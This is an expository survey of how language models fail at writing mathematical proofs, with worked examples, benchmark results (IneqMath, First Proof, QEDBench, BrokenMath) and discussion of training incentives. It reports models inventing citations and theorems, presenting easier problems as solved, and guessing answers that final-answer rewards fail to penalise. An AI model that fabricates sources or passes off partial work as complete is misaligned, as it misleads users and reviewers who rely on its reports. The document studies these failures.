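> Setting y = 0 gives f(x²) = x f(x). The equation becomes f(x² − y²) = f(x²) − f(y²), so f(u − v) = f(u) − f(v) for all u, v ≥ 0. Putting u = s + t and v = t gives f(s + t) = f(s) + f(t) for s, t ≥ 0. Every real number is a difference of two non-negative ones, so this holds for all real s and t. We can now compute f((x+1)²) in two ways. The first identity gives (x+1)f(x+1) = x f(x) + f(x) + x f(1) + f(1). Additivity gives f(x²) + 2f(x) + f(1) = x f(x) + 2f(x) + f(1). Comparing the two gives f(x) = x f(1).

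If f(s + t) = f(s) + f(t) for all integers s and t, then f is linear on the integers, since f(2) = 2f(1), f(3) = 3f(1) and so on. Drawing the same conclusion for the real numbers would be another invalid step, because there the equation also has very irregular solutions.

An integer problem shows the contrast well, because both Mahdavi and colleagues and *QED-Nano* include solutions to it. The task is to find all functions f from the integers to the integers with

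f(2x) + 2f(y) = f(f(x + y)).

The solutions are f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 2x + c for any integer c. The language model's solution that Mahdavi and colleagues print tries only functions of the form kx + c and dismisses all others because they lead to conditions that are "difficult to satisfy uniformly across all integers". The final answer is also wrong because it omits the zero function, which the model had found earlier. The commentary does not mention this omission.

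Qwen3-4B-Think came closer. It set x = 0 and then y = 0, and obtained

f(f(x)) = 2f(x) + f(0) and f(2x) = 2f(x) − f(0).

Qwen3-4B-Think began with two identities, guessed linear solutions, and claimed to prove that there were no others, but it listed the conclusions of such a proof without deriving them. It received 1 point out of 7. QED-Nano, which researchers made by training Qwen3-4B-Think to write proofs, began with the same identities. Unlike the base model, it substituted them into the original equation. This gives f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − f(0), so f(x) − f(0) is additive and f has the form kx + c. Substituting that form leaves k = 2, or k = c = 0. QED-Nano then checked that both families work and received 7 points.

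The proof that a value is the best or the only one can be much longer than the proof that it can be attained. The third problem of the 2021 USAMO starts with an empty n × n board. A move either places three stones on empty squares in an L shape, always in the same orientation, or clears a full row or column. The task is to find every n for which the board can become empty again.

The answer is the multiples of 3. Kimi-K2.6 gave a correct sequence of moves for these, and the checking program accepted its construction. To exclude other n, it sorted the columns by their remainders modulo 3 and counted the stones in each class as N₀, N₁ and N₂. It claimed that every L increases N₀ − N₁, N₁ − N₂ and N₂ − N₀ by exactly 1. That is impossible, because the three differences always add up to 0. It also wrote that clearing a row leaves the differences unchanged, and later that it changes them. The solution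 received 1 point. A valid argument uses polynomials:

> Number the rows and columns from 0 to n − 1. For each L placed with its corner in column i and row j, add a term xⁱyʲ, and let P(x, y) be the total. Reflect the board if necessary so that the stones placed correspond to P(x, y)(1 + x + y). A full row contributes a multiple of 1 + x + … + xⁿ⁻¹, and a full column a multiple of 1 + y + … + yⁿ⁻¹. If the board ends up empty, the stones placed equal the stones cleared, so P(x, y)(1 + x + y) = 0 whenever x and y are complex numbers other than 1 with xⁿ = yⁿ = 1. For such x and y, 1 + x + y = 0 only if x and y are the two non-real cube roots of 1, which requires n to be a multiple of 3. If n is not a multiple of 3, P is 0 at all these points. There are n − 1 choices for each variable, and P has degree at most n − 2 in each, so P is identically 0, which means that no L was ever placed.

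### Why half an argument can earn full marks

Let a, b, c again be non-negative with a + b + c = 3.

> At a = b = c = 1, ab + bc + ca = 3. So the maximum is 3.

This time the answer is correct, because 3(ab + bc + ca) ≤ (a + b + c)² = 9, but the argument is the same one that gave the wrong maximum for a²b + b²c + c²a. Final-answer grading gives this solution full marks and the earlier one none, so it rewards guessing a point that happens to be optimal, as the symmetric point often is in contest problems.

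The wording of a problem can let a solver reach the right value without proving that it is the best one. Sheng and colleagues turned proof problems into questions whose answers a program or model can check. For example, "prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab)" becomes "find the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab)". Trying a = b = 1 does not help prove the original inequality, but in the new version it shows that C is at most 2, so a solver can answer "2" correctly without having proved the inequality. Sheng and colleagues therefore also check the steps. In the study by Mahdavi and colleagues, at most 14.3% of any model's correct final answers came with a fully correct solution.

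Insisting on a full argument can lower a final-answer score. *QED-Nano* describes a procedure in which a model writes several proofs, evaluates them and revises the best, with instructions to reject anything that lacks rigour. On a set of final-answer problems, this procedure lowered the score of the model QED-Nano from 66.3% to 58.3%. The researchers explain that solutions that skip details or make simplifying assumptions often reach the right answer, and that the procedure replaces them with ones that look more rigorous but may be less accurate. The same procedure raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, from 61.5% to 69.8%, so the effect depends on the model.

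A reader can also miss the omission, because the example is easy to check and is correct. Every sentence about ab + bc + ca above is true, including the last. Phrases such as "the maximum 3 is attained at (1, 1, 1)" make the omission even harder to notice, because they present the bound as already known.

A reader can notice the gap by supposing that a better value exists and looking for a line, other than the conclusion, that would then be false. If some triple gave ab + bc + ca = 3.5, the calculation at (1, 1, 1) would still be correct. In a solution that also proves the bound, the inequality 3(ab + bc + ca) ≤ (a + b + c)² would be false for that triple, so the reader knows which line to check.

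## Unproved claims, invented results and altered problems

A contest solution usually uses a few theorems that every competitor knows. A research proof also relies on papers that only specialists have read, and the problem may take a page of definitions to state. Readers have to take more on trust, so they can more easily miss a cited result that does not exist or a proof of the wrong statement. Models now write such proofs in large numbers. OpenAI published work on 372 open problems in a single day in October 2026. Within days it had withdrawn 3 of the proofs and repaired 14 others, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

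Much of the detailed evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set questions whose answers they have found in their own research but not yet published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten such questions in *First Proof*, each with a human proof of about five pages or less. They tried the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and the mathematician who set each question wrote an analysis of the best answers. The answers to Questions 9 and 10 were essentially correct, and the mathematician who set Question 10 preferred the model's solution to her own.

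In a second round in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) gave ten new problems to four systems and had experts referee the solutions. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, Momus from Princeton, and one from UCLA.

### Citations that do not support the claim

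A cited source may exist but contain a different result.

> By Chebyshev's theorem, there is a prime between n² and (n+1)² for every positive integer n.

The sentence above is Legendre's conjecture, which is much stronger than Chebyshev's theorem. Chebyshev's theorem gives a prime between m and 2m for every m > 1. With m = n², it only places the prime between n² and 2n², and 2n² is greater than (n+1)² once n is at least 3.

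Some models cite results or papers that do not exist. In several attempts at Question 5, they attributed nonexistent lemmas to a real paper by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and in one attempt the model made up an entire paper. Problem 4 of the June round asks for a proof of an inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the same inequality and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such statement.

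In Problem 3, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness, which runs on the same model, each relied on two lemmas that it attributed to the literature. The referees did not find these lemmas in the cited sources. They constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas and pointed out that even a slightly weaker form of the corresponding ChatGPT lemma would imply an open conjecture.

A real theorem can also lose a word on the way. Problem 5 concerns a heat equation with random noise and asks whether it has at most one equilibrium distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro needed a certain property to hold from *every* starting state, and called this the "key point". The result it cited gives the property only from *almost every* starting state, which allows exceptions of total probability zero. A simpler process shows why the exceptions matter:

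> A point moves on the interval from 0 to 1. If it is at 0, it stays there; otherwise it jumps to a uniformly random place in the interval.

From almost every start, the next position is uniformly distributed, but the process has two equilibria, the uniform distribution and the one in which the point stays at 0 forever. Starting at 0 has probability zero under the uniform distribution, so a result about "almost every" start cannot rule out the second equilibrium. The referees wrote that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. ProofCouncil solved the same problem correctly, using an approach that the problem's human authors had not taken.

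In Question 2, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had to show that a certain integral is not zero. According to the post-mortem, it tried to make the integrand constant by using a "standard Howe-vector existence result" that is never true. Paul Nelson, who set the question, explains that the integrand cannot be made constant. In the simplest case the integral is a Gauss sum, such as ω − ω² with ω = e^(2πi/3). This sum equals i√3, which is not zero, but its two terms are different, so the integrand is not constant.

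### Assumed premises and circular arguments

If a writer gives no source at all, there is no citation to check.

> It is a standard fact that the sum of two irrational numbers is irrational. So √2 + √3 is irrational.

The conclusion that √2 + √3 is irrational is true, but the premise that the sum of two irrational numbers is always irrational is false, since √2 + (2 − √2) = 2. A valid proof has to use specific properties of √2 and √3. For example, if r = √2 + √3 were rational, then √6 = (r² − 5)/2 would also be rational, but √6 is irrational.

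Question 1, posed by Martin Hairer, is about a probability measure from quantum field theory. The problem is to determine whether shifting the measure by a smooth function changes which sets have probability zero. In some attempts, the model started from the claim that the measure has the same sets of probability zero as a simpler one, the free field. That is true in two dimensions but false in three, the case in the question. The model reasoned correctly from this false claim and so reached the wrong answer.

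A solution may also assume a premise that is true but nearly as hard to prove as the problem. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 depends on a "fact" about matroids (combinatorial structures that generalise linear independence), for which it cites one paper that proves a special case and another that is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but they spent a long time trying to prove it and found only ideas, not a proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote at length about the easy parts of the same problem and covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a recurring theme of the referee reports was that solutions gave meticulous detail for routine steps and very little for the most difficult ones.

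An argument is circular if the premise already contains the conclusion.

> By l'Hôpital's rule, the limit of (sin x)/x as x tends to 0 is the limit of (cos x)/1, which is 1.

L'Hôpital's rule requires the derivative of sin x, but the derivative at 0 is by definition the limit of (sin x)/x as x → 0, and the usual derivation of the formula for all x starts from that limit. A geometric argument avoids this circularity. For 0 < x < π/2, comparing areas gives sin x < x < tan x, so (sin x)/x lies between cos x and 1 and tends to 1 as x decreases to 0. Since (sin x)/x is even, the limit from the left is the same.

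Problem 2 of the June round adapts a theorem of Richard Schwartz, who proved that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. In the adapted version, the maps may distort the triangles that make up the band, so the theorem does not apply directly. Momus still applied the theorem to "any embedded ruled Moebius band". The referees replied that this claim is essentially the statement to be proved.

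### A different problem in place of the one posed

A valid proof can answer an easier question.

> Task: show that some real number is not a root of any non-zero polynomial with integer coefficients.
>
> Solution: a non-zero polynomial p has only finitely many roots, so we can choose a number that is not a root of p.

The solution chooses a new number for each polynomial, but the task asks for one number that works for all of them. Such numbers exist because one can list all the polynomials in a sequence, and therefore all their roots, while no sequence contains every real number.

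Several attempts at Question 2 contain this change. The question requires one function W that works for every representation π of a certain kind, but the models constructed a W that depended on π. Nelson notes that this makes the problem much easier and that the easier version has a well-known solution. Some attempts include an acknowledgement that they solve a weaker problem, which makes them honest partial results. The others present the weaker result as the answer.

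The task in Question 3 is to find a random process with a given long-run distribution, without describing its transition probabilities using the polynomials that define that distribution. The best attempts used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which works for any distribution because it calculates the transition probabilities from the formula for the target distribution. Some replaced the polynomials with an equivalent formula, which meets the wording of the condition but not its purpose. Other attempts switched to a related family of polynomials, for which the answer was already in a published paper.

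A proof can also change the problem by using a wrong definition or adding an assumption. Problem 10 is to prove that certain algebras are "properly proximal". Momus made up a definition of that term and cited a paper published before the concept existed in the required generality. *QEDBENCH* gives an example from a university algorithms course. The problem concerns arbitrary graphs, but models assumed that the graph was finite so that their induction would end.

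### Nearly correct proofs at university level

*QEDBENCH*'s example of a subtle but fatal gap, treating pointwise convergence as uniform, also confuses "one choice for all" with "a choice for each". Five models from 2025 attempted its 272 problems, and 48 experts graded the more than 1,300 resulting proofs. A proof needs at least 0.9 out of 1 to pass. In analysis, models often averaged about 0.88 but passed less often than this average suggests. *QEDBENCH* attributes the difference to the many proofs that scored 0.75, which had a sound structure but a few fatal gaps.

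Functions fₙ converge to f *pointwise* if, for every x and every ε > 0, there is an N such that |fₙ(x) − f(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N. They converge *uniformly* if, for every ε, a single N works for all x. Let fₙ(x) = xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1.

> Each fₙ is continuous, and fₙ(x) converges for every x. So the limit is continuous.

The first sentence is true. The limit is 0 for x < 1 and 1 for x = 1, so it is discontinuous at x = 1. The theorem behind the second sentence requires uniform convergence, which fails here. At x = 0.5, xⁿ falls below 0.01 by n = 7, but x = 0.99 needs n = 459 and x = 0.999 needs n = 4,603. No single n brings xⁿ below 0.01 for all x < 1, because for every n, xⁿ = 1/2 at x = 2^(−1/n).

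On the interval from 0 to 1/2, the same two sentences reach a true conclusion. Since xⁿ is at most 2⁻ⁿ there, the convergence is uniform and the limit, 0, is continuous. The argument is still invalid because it omits this bound.

A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the theorem is proved. Such scores can also keep the average high when many proofs fail. If 60% of proofs scored 1 and the rest scored 0.75, the average would be 0.9, although 40% of the proofs would fail. However, other mixtures of scores can produce the same average and pass rate, so these two figures are only indirect evidence that scores cluster at 0.75.

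### Local facts that do not fit together

Some proofs establish a property near every point and then assert it for the whole object.

> Around every point of a circle there is a short arc on which the angle is a continuous function of position. So there is a continuous angle function on the whole circle.

The first sentence is true and the second is false. Going once round the circle increases the angle by 2π, so the starting point would need two values. Functions on different arcs can be joined only if they agree wherever the arcs overlap, and no choice of angles makes them agree on every overlap.

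Question 8 asks whether one can always smooth a certain kind of surface, made of flat faces in four-dimensional space, while preserving a geometric condition called Lagrangian. The answer is yes, but the two best attempts at a proof have substantial gaps. Both correctly smoothed the surface near each vertex. One then assumed that the edges and vertices have non-overlapping neighbourhoods, which is impossible because every edge ends at a vertex. In the other, the smoothing near the vertices changed the shape near the edges, so the method for smoothing edges no longer applied. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set the question, writes that significant calculation could repair both proofs.

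Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap before he found the faulty step, because the solution contained no discussion of whether its local choices were compatible. Two other post-mortems use similar reasoning. The inequality in Question 4 holds for polynomials whose roots are all real but fails for polynomials in general, and the attempted proof never used the fact that the operation in question preserves real roots. In Question 7, the models used only two general properties of the space, and Shmuel Weinberger points to a known example that has both properties but doesn't satisfy the conclusion, so no proof from those properties alone can work. The faulty step was a lemma about fixed points that is false for a translation of the real line.

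### Four types of failure in eight proofs

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the failures in the February post-mortems into four types: fabricated citations, "premise smuggling" (assuming a claim the argument depends on), silent changes to the problem, and local-to-global gaps. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker Google model, write three proofs for Question 1, two for Question 2 and three for Question 5. None was correct, and all eight contained premise smuggling. One repeated the false claim about the free field and added, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory."

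They did not confirm that any of the 22 citations was invented. Their program matched 16 to real papers and left 6 undecided, but the matching was loose. It accepted one citation because a paper on gravitational waves had an author with the same surname. Some of the citations may therefore be invented.

Their category of assumed premises is broad. A search for phrases such as "standard argument" and "well-known", followed by a check by another model, found the fault in only four of the eight proofs. The other four contained no such phrase. They applied a theorem or a formula where its conditions do not hold, which many readers would call a misapplied theorem rather than an assumed premise.

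The study shows that a proof can cite real papers and still assume its main point, but it provides very little evidence of how often this happens, especially in stronger models. The eight proofs cover only three questions, which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose because the post-mortems linked them to invented citations or assumed premises. They left out Questions 3 and 8, their main examples of the other two types. A single reader, who had also defined the categories, judged the proofs. Even if the eight proofs had been independent and chosen at random, a true rate of 69% would produce eight out of eight about one time in twenty.

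Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also write that First Proof found invented citations to be the dominant fault in frontier models. The post-mortems do not support this. They report invented papers or lemmas only for Question 5. The only similar faults they report are the false "standard" result in Question 2 and, in Question 1, ChatGPT's description of a short sketch on Hairer's homepage as a detailed proof.

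### What expert referees accepted

The June round has a larger sample from stronger models. Abouzaid and colleagues recruited 30 experts and gave each modest research funding. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. The editors then gave the solution one of four verdicts, and "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" counted as passes.

A solution with a mathematical error could still pass. When in doubt, referees had to ask whether a mathematician in the field could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. If so, the solution needed minor revisions; otherwise, it needed major ones. Referees also had to give at least "minor revisions" to any comprehensible and correct solution, however bad its citations. Three systems passed Problem 2 by adapting Schwartz's earlier proof, and two of them never cited it.

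| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, but no single system passed on more than six. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating the seven as a score of 70%, and adds that "minor revisions" does not mean ready for publication. Technical faults also affected the results. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Problem 6 because of repeated errors on OpenAI's side, and the Momus team reported signs of timeouts that corrupted parts of its run.

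A solution could pass without fully answering the problem. In Problem 3, independent coins each show 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and have non-negative weights that add up to 1. The task is to find every p for which the weighted sum is at least p with probability at least p, for every choice of weights. This fails at p = 0.4 with three equal weights, because the sum reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins show 1, which has probability 0.352. ProofCouncil proved that the condition holds for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k when k ≥ 6, where k is an integer. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. This leaves most values below 1/3 open, but the human solution is also partial and proves the condition only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

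At least five of the 19 rejected solutions included an acknowledgment that they were incomplete. Flawed proofs often had only a few errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) excluded the system with the most errors and kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Thirteen of these were flawed, with 24 distinct errors in total, an average of fewer than two per flawed proof.

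In October 2026, the project tested five systems on ten new problems and, for the first time, gave negative marks for wrong answers. According to First Proof (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven and ProofCouncil, now built on Astra, solved nine. A system based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 made major errors in every solution. Citations remained a weakness even in correct work, and the referees found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the June and October results into one success rate because the problems and the scoring had changed. The new scoring gives a system a reason to leave a problem blank instead of submitting a doubtful proof. The results chart in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left some problems blank.

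## How often these errors occur and why models make them

The examples so far come from solutions that researchers chose to print, so they do not show how common each error is. Several groups have counted errors in larger sets of solutions, mostly written by models from the first half of 2025. The scores of these older models are a poor guide to how current models perform, but the counts still help show which errors are more common and test explanations of why models make them.

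### Right answers with faulty steps

The most detailed count of these errors is for inequality problems. Sheng and colleagues had olympiad medallists write 200 new test problems for IneqMath. In 96, the model must find the best constant, and in the other 104 it must choose the right relation between two expressions from six options. The researchers prompted models for "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps".

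Five language-model verifiers, each with its own instructions, judged each solution. One compared the final answer with the correct answer, and the other four each looked for a single kind of fault. A solution counted as correct only if all five passed it. On average over 24 models, 43.0% of the final answers were correct, but only 5.0% of the solutions passed every check.

| Fault | Average share of solutions that failed | Verifier's accuracy against human labels |
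|---|---|---|
| Logical gap | 85.0% | 0.96 |
| Toy case | 59.7% | 0.91 |
| Decimal approximation | 26.9% | 0.96 |
| Calculation error | 6.8% | 0.71 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a solution can fail several checks. The verifier for final answers matched the human labels every time.

Grok 3 mini, a small reasoning model from xAI, had the largest drop. It answered 71.5% of the problems correctly, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed all five checks. About three quarters of its solutions failed the toy-case check, so it may have found many of its answers by trying a few values. Some correct answers in the study may also be guesses. On the problems with six options, a random choice is right one time in six, and always giving the most common answer is right 26% of the time.

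The 85.0% for logical gaps covers solutions in which the verifier found missing transitions, unjustified claims or vague derivations, and it does not separate minor gaps from substantial ones. Some of these solutions may need only an extra line, so the figure is not a share of invalid proofs.

The 6.8% for calculation errors is probably much too low. Sheng and colleagues tested the calculation verifier on 80 solutions labelled by people, and report an accuracy of 0.71, a precision of 0.68 (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and a recall of 0.98 (the share of true positives that it found). These figures imply that it misjudged about 23 solutions, 22 of them in the same direction. If it passed 22 solutions that had calculation errors, it missed about two thirds of all such solutions. If it instead flagged 22 solutions that had none, it flagged nearly 70 of the 80 in total,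 which hardly fits the 6.8% that it flagged in the main test. On either reading, people found calculation errors in at least 40% of the solutions they labelled.

A length limit also lowered some scores. By default, reasoning models could write at most 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, and some apparently ran out before reaching an answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 7.0% of the problems correctly, yet none of its solutions failed the approximation check; an unfinished solution contains few steps that could fail it. In a separate experiment on 40 of the test problems, the same model scored 43% overall, compared with 6.0% in the main results.

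A higher token limit did not help every model. OpenAI's o3 improved from 21.0% to about 31%, but the older o1 stayed at 8.0% whether it could write 5,000 tokens or 40,000. The limit also affects the average failure rates. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the same problem, the rate for toy cases would be about 64% instead of 59.7%, while the rate for logical gaps would hardly change.

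### Three studies of complete proofs

Mahdavi and colleagues had seven evaluators grade solutions to 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023. The best of the five models, DeepSeek-R1, solved 3.8% of them fully. Two others, Gemini 2.0 and o1-mini, solved none. The evaluators sorted the faults into six fallacies:

- proof by example;
- a proposed method without verification;
- invented facts;
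- circular reasoning;
- trial and error;
- serious calculation mistakes.

Invented facts were the most frequent fallacy for four of the models and the second most frequent for the fifth. Unverified proposals, often introduced by a phrase such as "It is easy to show that", came next. Both were more common in problems without a final answer.

DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer to 63.2% of the problems that had one, but none of those answers came with a fully correct solution. o3-mini gave the right final answer to 48.3%, and 14.3% of those answers had a valid solution. These percentages may come from very small samples, since 63.2% matches 12 out of 19 and 48.3% matches 14 out of 29. If so, only two of o3-mini's right answers had a valid solution. The gap between answers and proofs is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

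The much larger Open Proof Corpus, by Dekoninck and colleagues, contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems by six models. Thirteen human judges found 43% of the proofs correct. That percentage depends heavily on how the researchers chose the problems. They aimed for a difficulty at which models would succeed about half the time, and added harder competitions when early scores were too high. In the main part of the corpus, the best model's success rate ranged from 18.0% on the IMO shortlist to 100% on eight problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates.

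In one study, people checked the arguments in solutions to 112 problems with final answers, looking only at solutions with the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer scores, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%. In the same paper, 59.5% of o3's answers are reported to contain a correct proof. The two o3 figures are compatible if the 59.5% is a share of all its answers, right or wrong, in which case roughly two thirds of its right answers came with a valid proof.

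Guo and colleagues tested models on RFMDataset, their set of 200 proof problems from middle school to undergraduate level. A Gemini 2.5 Pro model graded the proofs, and two versions of that model also had the highest scores, 59.0% and 59.5%. o1 and the first version of DeepSeek-R1 each scored 14.0%. People checked 240 of the grader's verdicts, and their labels had a correlation of 0.88 with the grader's.

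The human check covered only whether a proof was correct, not which kind of error it contained. In the faulty proofs, the grading model most often found an incomplete proof (54% on average), a violation of logic (44%), a vague argument (32%) or a hidden assumption (28%). Guo and colleagues found a similar distribution when GPT-5 did the grading, which is somewhat reassuring, although two models can share a bias.

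### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Toy cases appear in 59.7% of the solutions in IneqMath, but "Over Generalization" appears in only 7% of the faulty proofs in RFMDataset. The two categories are similar, and both studies used models from roughly the same period. However, IneqMath problems require answers that a few test values can suggest, while RFMDataset problems require proofs.

The percentages also measure different things. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues had people grade solutions to the 2025 USAMO and recorded only the first error in each solution. Their count of calculation errors therefore leaves out a wrong sum that comes after an unjustified assumption in the same proof.

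| Study | Problems | Graders | How it counts errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | 200 inequalities with a final answer | models | four faults, each checked in every solution |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 455 from IMO shortlists | people | six fallacies, several possible per faulty solution |
| Petrov and colleagues, *Proof or Bluff?* | 6 from the USAMO | people | four classes, first error only |
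| Guo and colleagues | 200 from school to university level | a model | ten types and "others", several possible per faulty proof |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 1,010 from competitions | people | correct or incorrect, without error types |

Even categories with the same name can differ. Mahdavi and colleagues counted a calculation mistake only if it was serious enough to undermine the conclusion, whereas the calculation check in IneqMath covers any wrong number. The prompts differ too. Guo and colleagues gave the models only the problem, while the Open Proof Corpus prompt asked for every step and warned that human judges would grade the proof. Some of the incomplete proofs in RFMDataset might have been complete if the prompt had asked for more detail. Guo and colleagues also told the models not to use coordinates in geometry problems, which made those problems harder.

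An average of these rates would therefore have no clear meaning. The four studies that report error types agree on a rough order, with missing or unsound justification more common than bad arithmetic. In IneqMath, the size of the difference is unclear because the count of calculation errors is doubtful.

### From the 2025 olympiads to those of 2026

When Petrov and colleagues graded models' solutions to the 2025 USAMO, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model released before the contest that scored above 5%, averaging 10.3 points out of 42 (about 25%). A May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 later reached 12.6 points (30%). Seven of the eleven models tested wrote a total of 168 solutions, and only one solution earned full marks. On the 2025 IMO a few months later, the models that Balunovic and colleagues tested still scored below 40%.

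Scores on the 2026 contests are far higher. LLM Stats' benchmark page *USAMO 2026* lists a score of 36 out of 42 (86%) for MiniMax M3. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model with public weights, scored 30 out of 42 on the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold medal threshold, and that frontier models had already achieved perfect scores.

The scores from the two years are only roughly comparable, because the problems and the grading both changed. People marked the 2025 USAMO solutions. For the 2026 contest, two models marked each proof against a scheme written by experts, and the lower mark counted. This guards against a generous grader, but not against an error that both models miss. Still, the change of graders is unlikely to explain such a large rise, from 25% to 86%.

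Total scores don't show which kinds of error have become rarer, but serious calculation mistakes seem to have declined early. The original DeepSeek-R1 made more of them on the 2025 USAMO than other models, while the version released in May 2025 made no serious ones.

Toy cases also became less common in some of the stronger models of 2025. In IneqMath, 88.5% of the solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite failed the toy-case check, but only 6.5% of those by o3 did. Logical gaps were more persistent, and 60.5% of o3's solutions still failed the check for them. Both of o3's rates may be too low, since the token limit cut some of its solutions short. Toy cases still occur, as in Qwen3.6-35B's argument from four small grids in the 2025 IMO tiling problem.

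The errors that remain in 2026 are harder to see. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov and colleagues observe that models now often prove challenging problems correctly, but when they fail, they often write incorrect proofs that look elegant. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that AI systems still fell short of top mathematicians on the First Proof research problems in June.

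### Rewards for final answers

The most common explanation for these errors concerns training. Many reasoning models learn mathematics through reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards the ones with the right final answer, and training makes similar solutions more likely. GRPO, a widely used method, makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the average for that problem and less likely if it is below.

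Suppose a model writes four solutions to the problem of maximising xyz when x + y + z = 6. The whole-proof marks in this table are invented, but a grader could plausibly give them.

| Solution | Answer | Reward for answer | Minus average (0.75) | Mark for proof | Minus average (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-GM, with 2, 2, 2 as the equality case | 8 | 1 | +0.25 | 7 | +4 |
| Tries 1, 2, 3 and 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −3 |
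| "Clearly largest when all are equal" | 8 | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | −2 |
| AM-GM, but squares instead of cubing | 4 | 0 | −0.75 | 4 | +1 |

With rewards for the answer, training encourages the two unproved solutions exactly as much as the proof, and discourages the solution that has the right method and one slip. With marks for the proof, all three of these effects are reversed except the encouragement of the valid proof, which becomes stronger. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, but this does not change any signs.)

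The table shows what rewards for final answers fail to discourage, but it does not prove that these rewards cause the errors in actual models. Mahdavi and colleagues conjecture that such rewards explain why invented facts are so frequent, but they did not test this. Dekoninck and colleagues credit another 2025 paper, *Right Is Not Enough*, with pointing out the gap between right answers and correct proofs. We would expect this gap if the explanation is right, but other causes could also produce it.

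The solutions themselves give more direct evidence that training may cause some errors. In training, models usually have to put the final answer in a marked box so that a program can find it. Petrov and colleagues found that many models also boxed an answer in USAMO problems that did not ask for one. In the fifth problem, where the answer is every even k, Alibaba's model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but then boxed only the number 2. This error seems to have come from the habit of boxing an answer.

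The use of decimals may be another effect of final-answer rewards. A decimal value is often enough to identify the right answer, so these rewards would not discourage approximation. In IneqMath, 79.0% of solutions by QwQ, a reasoning model, failed the approximation check, compared with 9.0% for Qwen2.5-72B, a general chat model from the same company. But only 19.0% of solutions by DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, failed this check, compared with 64.0% for the chat model Grok 3.

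Final-answer rewards cannot fully explain logical gaps. GPT-4o, a general chat model, failed the logical-gap check on 96.5% of its solutions, while QwQ, a reasoning model, failed on 70.5%. If training for reasoning were the main source of gaps, QwQ should fail more often. It is more likely that models already left out justifications and that rewards for final answers did little to correct this.

Some gaps may also arise when the model writes up its solution. Mahdavi and colleagues read some of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 show before their final text, and suggested that unverified proposals often appear because the model has trouble deciding which calculations to include. If so, the missing argument may be in the reasoning but not in the solution. A grader who sees only the solution cannot tell whether the model left the argument out or never had it.

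Guo and colleagues tested a related idea, that many errors are oversights that a model could correct if asked. They told three models to review each step, to prove any non-trivial theorem they used, or to do both. The best of these prompts raised the score of ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro from 24.5% to 29.0% and that of o4-mini from 21.0% to 24.5%. DeepSeek-R1 gained only half a point with the best prompt and lost 4.5 points with another. Oversights may explain some of the errors, but the prompts did not fix most of the faulty proofs.

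### Proving what the user asks for

The wording of a "prove that" problem implies that the statement is true. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) examined what models do when it is false. GPT-5-mini turned problems from 2025 competitions into plausible false statements, and an IMO medallist revised or discarded the results, leaving 501 problems.

One of them is a version of the USAMO problem about a polynomial P whose divisors of degree k all have a zero coefficient. The original asks for a proof that P has a non-real root. The altered version asks for a proof that P has none. A counterexample takes one line:

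> Let P(x) = x² + 1 and k = 1. No real polynomial of degree 1 divides P, so the condition holds, but the roots of P are i and −i.

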